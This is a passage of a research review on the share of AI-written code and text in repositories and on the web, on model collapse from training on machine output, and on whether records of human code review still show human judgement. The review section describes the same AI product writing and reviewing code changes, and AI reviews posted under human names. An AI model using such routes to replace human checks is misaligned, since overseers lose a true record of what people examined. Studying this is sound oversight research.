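In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for comments crediting an AI tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT", instead of using AI detectors. After filtering out comments that mentioned AI for other reasons, they were left with 19,816 files. They then identified which part of each file the comment referred to. They checked 100 of the resulting functions by hand, and 87 appeared to be AI-generated.

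For comparison, they took human code from the same repository, written before its earliest known AI commit. They chose code in the same programming language, from a nearby folder and of similar length, and only from periods when the project had reached a mature size. This removes most differences of subject, house style and age. Some of the comparison code may still be AI-written, because a programmer may have used AI for months before anyone mentioned it in a comment.

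Mao and colleagues found only small differences between the AI code and the human code on more than 50 measures of structure, style and quality, much smaller than laboratory studies had reported. They suggest that developers use AI carefully on real projects. These smaller differences make prevalence harder to estimate, because a detector trained on laboratory examples is likely to be less accurate on real repositories than its test scores imply.

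One study reports the opposite trend from the others. In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran existing detectors on code and comments from October 2021 to October 2025 in eight active repositories, including the data-analysis library Pandas. The share of code the detectors flagged as likely AI fell over those four years, while the share of comments they flagged stayed roughly stable.

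AI use is unlikely to have fallen. In October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, few programmers could have been using AI, so most of the early flags must have been false positives. Ji and colleagues had no labelled code from these repositories and relied on the detector's default threshold. The decline in flagged code could mean that programmers' style drifted away from the patterns the detector flags, or that the detector misses the output of newer models. Like Wang and colleagues, Ji and colleagues found flagged code mostly in tests, but the same doubt about predictable code applies to both findings.

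### What companies report

Outside researchers can rarely examine private code, so the evidence about it comes mostly from companies' own statements. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) cites two. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the share written by Claude at "70, 80, 90 percent". Ji and colleagues note that Microsoft gave a figure of 20% to 30% for code in its repositories in 2025.

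In a more recent statement, reported by the news site Decrypt in October 2026, Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. These figures are compatible because a person can take part in a change without writing most of its code. For example, an engineer might ask an agent for a feature, reject its first attempt and correct a few lines of the second. The 88% can't be read as the human-written share because it includes changes like this one, where a machine wrote nearly all the code.

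These companies sell AI coding tools and benefit from reporting a high number. They also don't explain in these statements how they count a line that a tool proposed and a person then changed. Daniotti and colleagues note that their 30% estimate for US developers is very close to the shares claimed at Google and Microsoft. The match is encouraging, but their estimate is based on functions in public Python projects, while the companies' figures are based on unspecified units of private code in many languages.

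Surveys reach a wider range of employers. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* reports that 27.4% of code was AI-authored in the company's first-quarter analysis. DX asked developers to estimate how much of their code AI had generated "without major human rewrites", which is close to the definition of machine-written code used here. It warns that developers may underreport when agents work unsupervised and overreport when they think their employer rewards AI use.

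### Estimating a share from word frequencies

A short complaint or job advert gives a classifier little evidence of whether a machine wrote it. Researchers with a large collection can estimate the machine-written share of the whole collection from its vocabulary, without classifying each item.

Suppose a word appears in 1% of human-written sentences and 11% of machine-written ones. If it appears in 3% of the sentences in a new collection, the machine-written share is (3 − 1) / (11 − 1), or 20%. This is the same calculation as the correction for detector errors, with the word used as a very poor detector. The word is too weak as evidence to accuse any one writer, but over a million sentences it gives a fairly precise estimate of the machine-written share.

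Real estimates combine many words. From known human and machine text, researchers work out the probability of each sentence $x_i$ under human word frequencies, $P(x_i)$, and under machine ones, $Q(x_i)$. They then look for the machine-written share $\alpha$ that makes the whole collection most likely, which is the value that maximises

$$\sum_i \log\bigl[(1-\alpha)\,P(x_i)+\alpha\,Q(x_i)\bigr].$$

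In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this kind of estimate on text from January 2022 to September 2024. They estimated $\alpha$, the share of sentences that AI generated or substantially modified. For corporate press releases on the distribution service Newswire, this share reached 24.3% in December 2023 and was 23.8% in September 2024. It was about 16% on PRNewswire, another such service, and 13.7% for press releases from United Nations country teams.

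Job postings on LinkedIn showed much less AI writing. In the full sample, which ran to October 2023, the share was 3% to 4%. Large firms dominate that sample, and they often repost old adverts. Among firms that advertised no more than two jobs a year, the share was 5% to 10% for most occupations. Among these firms, the share reached 14.1% for those founded after 2015 and was 4.0% for those founded before 1980.

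The researchers also examined 687,241 consumer complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US financial regulator. The estimated machine-written share was 1.5% before ChatGPT's release, which can only be false positives. It rose to 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% a year later.

To test the method, Liang and colleagues mixed human texts from before ChatGPT with machine-written ones in known proportions. The estimates came out slightly high. A Newswire mixture that was 20% machine-written produced an estimate of 22.6%, and one that was 22.5% produced 25%. Going by those tests, the 23.8% for September 2024 corresponds to a true share of about 21%. Heavy human editing lowers the estimates because it removes the telltale words, so the researchers describe their figures as a lower bound.

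Cell Press announced the study's publication in October 2025 in *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI*, which puts the average share of AI-written text at 17% across the corporate and governmental writing studied. Liang, Zhang and several of the same colleagues also made a population-level estimate of language model use in 1.1 million scientific papers in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (2025).

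### A writing style that spread through GitHub

Recent evidence on workplace writing comes from pull requests, in which programmers propose a change to a code base and describe it for reviewers. In August 2026, Gruber (2026) quoted Louis Abraham's project page about his analysis of these descriptions. Abraham used a program to group them by wording, without specifying the styles in advance, and found eight writing styles. One style rose from 1.0% of descriptions at the start of 2025 to 45% by the middle of 2026. Gruber identifies it as Claude's style.

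The machine-written share may be higher or lower than 45%. The group was tiny at the start of 2025, when programmers were already using AI, so it probably reflects the habits of one family of models. Descriptions by other models may fall into the other seven groups. The 45% may also include descriptions by people who have picked up the style or who fill in a template that Claude wrote. Abraham's figure measures the spread of a style, and there is no detection rate or false positive rate with which to correct it.

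An ordinary change in how people write is unlikely to take one style from 1% to 45% of all descriptions in eighteen months. Declared use is much lower, with about 5% of commits to widely used packages carrying a mark declaring AI use in July 2026. The two samples differ, and a programmer can write code by hand and have a tool describe it, but the gap is consistent with a lot of undeclared AI writing.

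This matters for training because a pull request description looks like a programmer explaining their own reasoning. A developer who collects these descriptions from 2026 will get many that a model wrote, some of them about code that it also wrote.

### The web

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, is the newest broad measurement of AI use in web text. The researchers ran 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026 through Open Pangram, a freely available detector. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing.

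That snapshot includes many pages older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. It is probably higher among the newest of these pages, because the group includes pages from early 2023, when AI writing was still rare. The share may be different for undated pages, since only a minority of pages are dated and they are not a random sample of the web.

The detector gives each page a score from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI). Pew Research Center counted pages that scored 0.2 or more, so a page that a person wrote and AI polished can count. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which gives its false positive rate. If it catches every machine-written page, the corrected share for July 2026 is 9%. If it catches 85%, the corrected share is 11%. The correction makes little difference here, but it does matter whether the share covers all pages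 or only recent ones.

AI text is most common on commercial sites. In the first half of 2026, the detector flagged 9.4% of pages on .com addresses, 4.6% on .org and about 1% on .edu and .gov. The .gov figure is too close to the false positive rate to be good evidence of AI writing. It is also based on just 669 pages, of which the detector flagged about five.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* that about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, up from roughly zero before ChatGPT. They sampled pages by the month the Internet Archive first saved them, from August 2022 to May 2025. They took the longest paragraph of each page and dropped pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words.

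Pew describes its own 35% as broadly in line with this result, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks. Dolezal and colleagues measured new sites in 2025, while Pew measured everything dated from late 2022 to July 2026. Both studies also used detectors from the company Pangram, so any blind spot or bias common to those detectors would affect both results.

Bestvater and colleagues also tracked individual features of style, and their results show how quickly a vocabulary test can become outdated. Words on their list of AI favourites, such as "delve" and "tapestry", occurred 25.7 times per 10,000 words in early 2024 and 26.0 times in early 2026. Over the same two years, both the flagged share of .com pages and the use of em dashes more than doubled. Newer models evidently use the listed words less. An estimate based on the vocabulary of 2023 would have shown AI writing levelling off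 when it was still spreading.

The same problem may lie behind the plateau that Liang and colleagues found in 2024. Their main estimates used text from GPT-3.5. When they repeated the press-release estimates with text from a model released in August 2024, the estimated shares were slightly higher. They consider both saturation and better-disguised AI writing possible explanations.

### Why the figures differ

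The published shares are hard to compare because almost every study counts something different.

| Source | What it counts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* | Commits with a declared AI mark | Commits to widely used public packages, July 2026 | 5% |
| *Agentic Much* | Projects with any trace of a coding agent | 128,018 projects, to February 2026 | 24% |
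| Daniotti and colleagues | Functions, by classifier | New or heavily rewritten public Python functions, US, December 2024 | 30% |
| Anthropic's chief executive, in Koren and colleagues | Code written by Claude | The company's own code, September 2025 | 70–90% |
| Liang and colleagues | Sentences that AI wrote or heavily changed | Press releases on Newswire, September 2024 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages with signs of AI writing or editing | English-language web pages of any age, July 2026 | 10% |
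| Dolezal and colleagues | AI-generated or AI-assisted sites | Newly published websites, mid-2025 | 35% |

The machine-written share of a project can differ tenfold depending on whether it is measured in commits or lines. If a project has 95 human commits of 20 lines each and five agent commits of 500 lines each, the agent made 5% of the commits but wrote 57% of the lines. Agent output on this scale is plausible. In one repository that Anthropic published, a C compiler, Claude made 3,957 commits and added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. A training corpus consists of tokens, so shares of lines or words are more relevant than shares of commits, pages or projects.

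The denominator also matters, because a share of new work measures what people and machines are producing now, while a share of everything in a crawl measures what a developer downloads. Of these figures, Pew's 10% comes closest to describing the raw material of pre-training, because developers train on Common Crawl. However, they filter it first, and the figure counts every page equally, regardless of length.

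AI use can also be higher or lower in private code than in public code. Companies can buy expensive tools and push their staff to use them, while volunteers choose for themselves, but some firms restrict AI for security reasons. Daniotti and colleagues had to assume similar rates of use in both when they estimated the economic value of AI coding. There is even less evidence for office documents. Firms publish press releases and job adverts, but none of these studies sampled internal memos, e-mails or reports.

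### What the timing says about mandates

None of these studies recorded whether a writer's employer required AI, so they can't separate the effect of mandates from that of free choice. AI's share of press releases rose during 2023 and then levelled off, and its share of US Python functions had reached about 30% by the end of 2024. The mandates at companies such as Meta, Accenture and Amazon came in 2025 and 2026, too late to explain this first large rise, though some employers may have pushed AI earlier.

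The consumer complaints are further evidence that people use AI without an employer telling them to. The machine-written share of those complaints reached 17.7%, slightly above the figure for press releases on PRNewswire. Many people will use AI for a writing task they find tedious or difficult if it is available.

Mandates are a more plausible explanation for the increases since 2025, but better models and cheaper agents arrived at the same time. Ji and colleagues flagged more code in company-run repositories than in community-run ones, which is consistent with employers driving AI use, but also with companies simply paying for better tools. A single employer can also have a large effect on the measured rate. NuGet, the .NET package collection, had the highest declared rate of any large collection in *A year of AI disclosure*, at 6.84% of commits. Repositories belonging to Microsoft, which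 sells Copilot, supplied 96% of the marked commits, and without them the rate falls to 0.88%. The records don't show whether Microsoft's engineers were following an order or trying out their company's own product.

Mandates give staff a reason to overstate their AI use, so declared and self-reported shares of AI-written work could rise even at a company where people write as much by hand as before. Classifiers and word counts are less affected because they analyze the finished work. But researchers have so far applied them to public code and published text, where they usually can't tell which authors were under a mandate.

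## What machine-written data does to models trained on it

Machine-written text causes models to collapse when each generation trains only on the previous generation's output. Developers instead keep older human text, add new material and filter the result, and under those conditions most experiments find slow damage, no damage or an improvement. The fourth premise, that the substitution makes models worse, is therefore wrong for pre-training if "worse" means collapse. It may still hold in a weaker form, for rare subjects and for qualities that no automatic check measures.

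### Why refitting loses variety

The simplest case of model collapse uses a normal distribution (a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$) in place of a language model. The first curve is fitted to $M$ measurements of something people made, such as the lengths of $M$ sentences. Each later curve is fitted only to $M$ new values drawn from the curve before it. These draws stand for the next model's training corpus.

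Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit the curve, chooses the mean and variance that make the data most probable. Its estimate of the variance is

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(x_i-\bar x)^2,$$

where $\bar x$ is the sample's own mean. A sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the estimate comes out low, on average by a factor of $1-1/M$. The next sample comes from this narrower curve, and the next fit narrows it again. After $n$ generations the expected variance is

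$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_n^2]=\left(1-\frac1M\right)^{n}\sigma_0^2.$$

With $M=100$, each generation loses 1% of the variance, and after 100 generations about 37% remains.

Dividing by $M-1$ instead of $M$ doesn't fix this. It keeps the expected variance at its original level, but only because the variance grows by chance in a few runs, which pulls up the average. In a typical run the variance still falls, to about 36% of its original level after 100 generations.

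Rare patterns are the most likely to disappear when models train on other models' output. A phrase that appears in 1% of documents has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100. If a model only reproduces the frequencies in its sample, it will then give the phrase a probability of zero, and later models trained only on its output can't recover it. A phrase in half the documents will almost certainly be in the sample. Real corpora hold trillions of tokens, so common grammar is safe too, but an obscure programming library may appear in only a few dozen files, which is a small sample even in a very large corpus.

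Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) published the first prominent result on real language models in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and used the model to generate the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and used it to generate another.

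When the researchers kept none of the original text, later models predicted real Wikipedia text less well. They increasingly produced text that was most probable under the earlier models, along with errors that the original model would never have made. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers instead kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, the damage was minor.

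### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) made the main reply in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They argue that developers add machine-written data to what they already have, whereas the experiments that end in collapse throw the old data away. They analysed a linear regression, in which each generation fits a line to noisy data generated from the previous fit. If new data replaces the old, the expected test error after $n$ fits is $n$ times the error of the first. If the data accumulates, the factor is

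$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.64,$$

so the error never reaches even twice its starting level.

The squares are easiest to see when the model estimates only a mean. Let $\hat\mu_{i-1}$ be the last estimate. The next batch of $M$ values scatters around it, so the batch has mean $\hat\mu_{i-1}+\varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is random error with variance $\sigma^2/M$. A model that sees only this batch takes on the whole of $\varepsilon_i$, and after 100 generations the error variance is 100 times $\sigma^2/M$. A model that pools the batch with all earlier data gives it a weight of only $1/i$:

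$$\hat\mu_i=\hat\mu_{i-1}+\frac{\varepsilon_i}{i}.$$

In generation $i$, the new error adds $\sigma^2/(Mi^2)$ to the variance, and after 100 generations the total is $1.63\sigma^2/M$. By then human data makes up only 1% of the pool, but it still anchors the estimate because each later batch inherits the position set by the human data.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in small language models trained on children's stories and in models that generate molecules and images. The models got steadily worse when machine-generated data replaced the original data, but keeping the original data and adding the generated data to it stopped the decline.

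### Which setting resembles a real corpus

Accumulating data is closer to practice than replacing it, since archives such as Common Crawl keep old pages and developers go on using them. But the theory assumes that the training set grows indefinitely, while a developer can train on only a limited number of tokens. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this case by letting human and machine data accumulate but training each generation on a sample of fixed size. Performance worsened slowly across generations, without the runaway decline that replacement causes.

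Their setting leaves out new human text, which still arrives every year. A variant of the mean-estimation example shows how much it helps. Suppose a share $h$ of each corpus is fresh human data, the rest comes from the previous model, and the developer keeps nothing old. The error variance then settles at

$$\frac{1}{1-(1-h)^2}$$

times its level with human data alone. Pew Research Center's 35% for signs of AI writing in pages since ChatGPT suggests an $h$ of about 65%, and the error then ends up only 14% higher. At 10% human data it would be 5.3 times as high.

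This arithmetic treats the machine's mistakes as random, but models also share biases that don't average out. If every model shifts its output by $\delta$ in the same direction, for instance towards longer sentences, the bias in the example settles at $\delta(1-h)/h$, which is about half of $\delta$ when 65% of the data is human and nine times $\delta$ when 10% is. Collecting more data with the same mixture doesn't reduce this bias.

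In *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues prove that in regression, even when synthetic data makes up as little as 1% of the training set, it can create an error that a larger training set does not remove. They call this collapse, though a model that stops improving is a much milder problem than one that starts producing nonsense. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues count eight definitions of the term in the research and argue that several of the worst scenarios depend on conditions developers can easily avoid.

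The most useful evidence on pre-training itself comes from *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of web text and synthetic text. The synthetic text was either web pages that a model had rephrased or textbook-style material that a model had written from scratch. With a large data budget, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text alone. Training on textbook-style text alone gave notably higher loss in many subject areas, and models trained on mixtures containing it showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts.

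These experiments cover a single round of training on machine output, so they can't rule out harm that builds up over many rounds. They show that the kind of machine text matters as much as the amount. A rephrased page keeps the facts and subject a person chose, while a textbook written from scratch contains only what the model already had. Office work under a mandate probably includes both kinds. An engineer's notes tidied by a chatbot resemble the rephrased pages, and a report generated from a one-line prompt resembles the textbooks.

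Public datasets offer a rough check on the net effect. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Broader collection and better filtering over those six years outweighed any harm machine text did to the 2025 dataset.

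But Patel and Han did not vary authorship, so the 2025 dataset might have been better still without the machine text. They also used relatively easy, mostly multiple-choice tests, which would be unlikely to reveal the loss of rare knowledge.

### Checking the data before training

Filtering can make harmful synthetic data useful because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Model Collapse* by having models calculate the eigenvalues of matrices and summarise news articles. Models trained on unfiltered machine output got worse at both tasks. Selecting the better examples with a verifier prevented the decline, even when the verifier made mistakes.

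The verifier adds information that the generator lacked, but it also adds its own errors. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows for linear regression that repeated rounds of verified data improve the model at first and then pull it towards the verifier's own estimate. Unless the verifier is perfectly reliable, the gains level off and may reverse.

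This method works well for code because a computer can test a program by running it. Suppose 60% of the programs a model writes are correct, and a set of tests passes every correct program and one in ten of the wrong ones. Of 100 programs, 60 correct ones and four wrong ones pass, so the share of wrong programs falls from 40% to about 6%.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training the largest Llama 3 model on its own coding answers didn't help, and could even make it worse, until Meta checked the answers. Meta checked each solution's syntax and ran it against unit tests (short programs that check one piece of code), which the model also wrote. It returned any errors to the model to fix and kept the solutions that eventually passed. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first but right after correction.

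Meta also had earlier versions of the model grade code for correctness and style, and at first kept only the examples with perfect marks. This stricter filter lowered benchmark results because it removed a disproportionate number of the hardest problems. Filtering can therefore remove rare material that it is supposed to help preserve.

### What tests don't catch in code

A test checks a program's behaviour only in the cases its writer thought of, and it doesn't detect duplicated code. Five copies of a function can all pass, and if someone later fixes a bug in one, the other four still have it. GitClear, a company that sells code-analysis tools, examined 211 million changed lines of code in *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025). Copied and pasted lines rose from 8.3% of changes in 2021 to 12.3% in 2024, while lines that programmers moved when reorganising code fell from about 25% to under 10%.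 AI assistants spread during those years, and the trend fits the common complaint that they add new code instead of reusing what exists, but it doesn't prove that they caused the change.

Developers can remove exact and near-exact copies by comparing the text. Uniform style is harder to filter out. A model may solve a hundred different problems with the same structure, error handling and popular library. Every solution can be correct, but a corpus full of them contains fewer ways of solving a problem than one that a hundred programmers wrote. Poor design is even harder to filter out, because the problems it causes appear only when somebody tries to change the program months later.

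Mandates could increase the amount of code that needs filtering and also make tests less effective as a filter. Wang and colleagues found that AI-written code was concentrated in tests. If an agent misreads a request and writes both the program and its tests, the tests may repeat the mistake, so the wrong program passes. Even tests that experts have reviewed can be wrong. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that the company stopped using a popular coding benchmark partly because some of its tests were too narrow or too wide for the task.

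Much of the code in a crawl can't be run, including fragments, configuration files and programs that need a private database or an obsolete version of a library. Developers filter this code using weaker signals, such as a project's popularity or a model's rating of the code's quality. Execution filtering has succeeded in post-training, where developers set the problems and control the environment, but it works on only part of a pre-training corpus.

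### Machine text that nobody chose

A developer can remove synthetic data it commissioned and retrain if the results are disappointing, but it can't do the same with machine-written text it unknowingly collected through a web crawl or a purchased archive of office documents.

The difference affects even developers who like synthetic data. Kang and colleagues found that the best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. Suppose a developer aims for that share and fills the other 70% with supposedly human web text. If 10% of the web text is machine-written, which is Pew's figure for the whole crawl, the real machine-written share of the training data is 37%. If the developer uses only recent pages, and 35% of those are machine-written, the share is about 55%. The unplanned machine-written text may also be the less useful kind, written from scratch and never checked.

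Some developers try to avoid training their models on other models' output altogether. Microsoft AI (2026) made "learned, not inherited" capabilities a design principle for its model MAI-Thinking-1. It considers distillation (training a model to imitate another model's output) a faster way to add abilities, but says it makes the resulting model harder to steer. A company can decline to order such data, but it can't apply the principle to web pages and code of unknown origin.

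Undetected machine text may be better training data than raw model output because people have usually selected it. A programmer who rejects three suggestions and commits the fourth has verified the model's output. Mandates may weaken this selection, since someone who has to meet a quota has less reason to reject a poor draft. Mandated text could therefore be worse training data than text from people who chose to use AI. Nobody has yet tested this by training models on both kinds.

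### When the test set is machine-written too

Authorship also matters in the data developers use to measure a model. They hold some text out of training and calculate the model's loss on it. To get the loss, also called log-perplexity, they divide the sum that pre-training minimises by the number of tokens. A lower loss is better.

In November 2026 OpenAI reported a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that produced new results in mathematics. These losses correspond to probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the typical next token. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that developers use this measure to compare models and to set shared safety standards.

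In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) compared the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on test data from OpenAI's own codebase. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Anthropic responded with its own curve, which also falls. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. He is more critical of using loss to set a limit on AI development, noting that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training.

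At first sight these curves are strong evidence against collapse. OpenAI's newest models learned from a web with more machine text than ever, and their predictions improved faster than before. Whether the curves support that conclusion depends on who wrote the test code. If a share $w$ of its tokens is machine-written, the reported loss is

$$L=(1-w)\,L_{\text{human}}+w\,L_{\text{machine}}.$$

Suppose 30% of the test code is machine-written and the loss on human code stays at 0.90. Newer models have been trained on much more output from the same family of tools, so their loss on the machine-written part might fall from 0.80 to 0.40. The reported loss would then drop from 0.87 to 0.75, even though the models were no better at predicting human code. That drop is nearly as large as the one between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76.

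The age of the code would help settle this. Code from 2020 would be almost entirely human-written, while code from autumn 2026 might be mostly machine-written. According to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent usage has recently been doubling about every month.

Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, describes the test set as internal code reserved for evaluation, and 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, describes it as a fixed snapshot of internal data. Neither gives its date or the share that machines wrote. OpenAI was already testing GPT-4.5 on its internal code repository, which it kept out of training, according to an undated summary by the software company Weights & Biases. But overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) refers to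 the "current main evaluation dataset", so the code used for the new figures may be more recent.

Without the date and authorship, nobody can tell from the curve whether the models got better at predicting human code, machine code or both. The curve can't show that machine text in the corpus did no harm, or that the test set makes the newer models look better than they are. A recent snapshot would also contain libraries that didn't exist when OpenAI trained GPT-3.5, which would raise that model's loss whether people or machines wrote the code.

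Even if people wrote every line of the test code, the fall in loss would not isolate the effect of machine text, because so much else changed. OpenAI attributes most of this year's faster fall to long-term research and computing power, and only a small part to AI automation, according to *OpenAI又想叫暂停* (苏, 2026). A commenter on the forum LessWrong suggests that OpenAI fixed problems that had held back its pre-training for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once (gw, 2026, *gw's Shortform*). *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) mentions that developers adjust the amount of code in the training mixture, and a model trained on more code usually predicts code better.

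The measurement may account for some of the curve's shape. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits the test set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact, though the blog's author doubts this explanation. The post also raises the possibility that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so such a change can alter the loss per token even if the model is equally good.

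Broader measures of ability haven't shown the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss on held-out text doesn't measure that skill.

An average can also hide the damage that collapse theory predicts. If rare patterns make up 1% of the test tokens and the loss on them rises from 3 to 5, the overall loss rises by only 0.02. At the pace that Cotra and Denain measured in 2026, general improvement would cancel that out in less than two months. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by measuring how well a model fits each of 546 separate domains. OpenAI could similarly report loss separately for code that its staff wrote before 2021, when capable code generators were not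 yet available, and for code written since. If loss on the older code kept falling, including on its rarest patterns, that would be good evidence that models are still getting better at predicting human code despite the machine text in their training.

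## When records of human review no longer show human judgement

Machine-written text can make good training data, but oversight data is meant to show what people noticed, could do or decided. One of its three main kinds is code reviews and corrections, which are the comments, requested changes and approvals that a piece of work receives. People usually take an approval to mean that someone examined the change and found it acceptable. A developer who trains a monitoring model on reviews hopes it will learn what experienced engineers object to. If the reviewer pasted in a chatbot's comments, the review records what the chatbot flagged, and the model learns to imitate the chatbot.

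Human performance baselines record how well or how fast people do a task. Researchers compare models with these baselines, or use them to work out how much AI helps. If participants use AI without disclosing it, the baseline measures people working with AI, and the difference between human and machine looks smaller than it is.

Expert verdicts are specialists' judgements of AI work, such as whether a code change is fit to use. Researchers treat them as a standard independent of the model they are testing. If an expert gets a verdict from a similar model, the verdict may show only that the two models agree.

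### Who reviews AI-written code

Public code provides the most evidence on reviews. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had written for GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. They found no recorded review for 61%. Of the rest, AI agents alone reviewed 59%, people alone reviewed 10%, and both reviewed 31%. Overall, a person visibly took part in reviewing only 16% of these pull requests.

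Many of the comments people wrote did not judge the code. About 28% were instructions to an agent, for example to fix a formatting error, and another 7% were commands to other automated tools. Duma and colleagues classed the remaining 65% as human review, but this category includes "thanks" and "LGTM" (looks good to me) as well as detailed criticism. They tried to separate the two, but their annotators disagreed too often.

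In repositories with both agent-written and human-written changes, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of each kind. But people alone handled 25% of the reviews of human-written changes and only 8% of the reviews of agent-written ones. Instructions to agents made up 26% of human comments on agents' changes, compared with under 2% on people's changes. Counting the changes that a person commented on would not show these differences. It would also leave out changes that maintainers (the people who decide which changes enter a project) read carefully and accepted without comment.

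AI review is less common outside popular repositories. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests and found an AI review on 248,641 (8.8%). In most of these, the same product wrote and reviewed the change. They warn that this complicates research that treats GitHub reviews as evidence of human decisions.

Both studies identify AI reviewers mainly by their account names or by signatures in the text. If an engineer asks a chatbot to review a change and posts the answer under their own name, Duma and colleagues' method counts the review as human. Staff with an AI usage quota have a reason to do this, so the reported human share may be too high, particularly if the practice is common in private workplaces.

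People may also put more effort into reviewing AI code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. The reviewers may have been scrutinizing the code more closely, or they may have had to repeat instructions to an agent that kept making mistakes.

### Review in open-source AI research

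Human review is especially important in AI research because an unnoticed mistake can end up in the next model. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) tracked human review in 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations, comparing the period from October 2025 to June 2026 with the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common. By the second quarter of 2026, about 17% of pull requests had traceable signs of AI use, a lower bound on actual use.

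Bodkin and colleagues used two main measures. The review rate is the share of merged (accepted) changes that a person other than the author formally reviewed within eight weeks. The comment rate is the number of line-specific comments from human reviewers per thousand lines changed, calculated only for changes that a person reviewed. They counted at most 20 comments per reviewer on any one change, so that a few long arguments wouldn't dominate the result.

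They reported separately on 42 high-volume accounts, each of which merged at least 300 changes in at least one quarter. That volume suggests automation, though not necessarily AI.

| Merged changes | Review rate, early 2024 | Review rate, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI detected | – | 71% | – | 1.4 |
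| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The lower review rate for AI changes depends on how the researchers average across projects, so it may not mean that people check AI code less often. The figures in the table pool all changes, so a repository with thousands of changes has far more influence than one with fifty. When Bodkin and colleagues instead weighted each repository by its number of core contributors, the gap disappeared, and the review rate in June 2026 was 78% for both groups.

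A gap like this can arise even if no reviewer treats AI code differently, because projects that review less may produce a larger share of the AI changes than of other changes. Suppose one project reviews 50% of its changes and another reviews 90%, whether or not AI was used. If the first project produces 60% of the AI changes but 20% of the others, the pooled review rate is 66% for AI changes and 82% for the rest.

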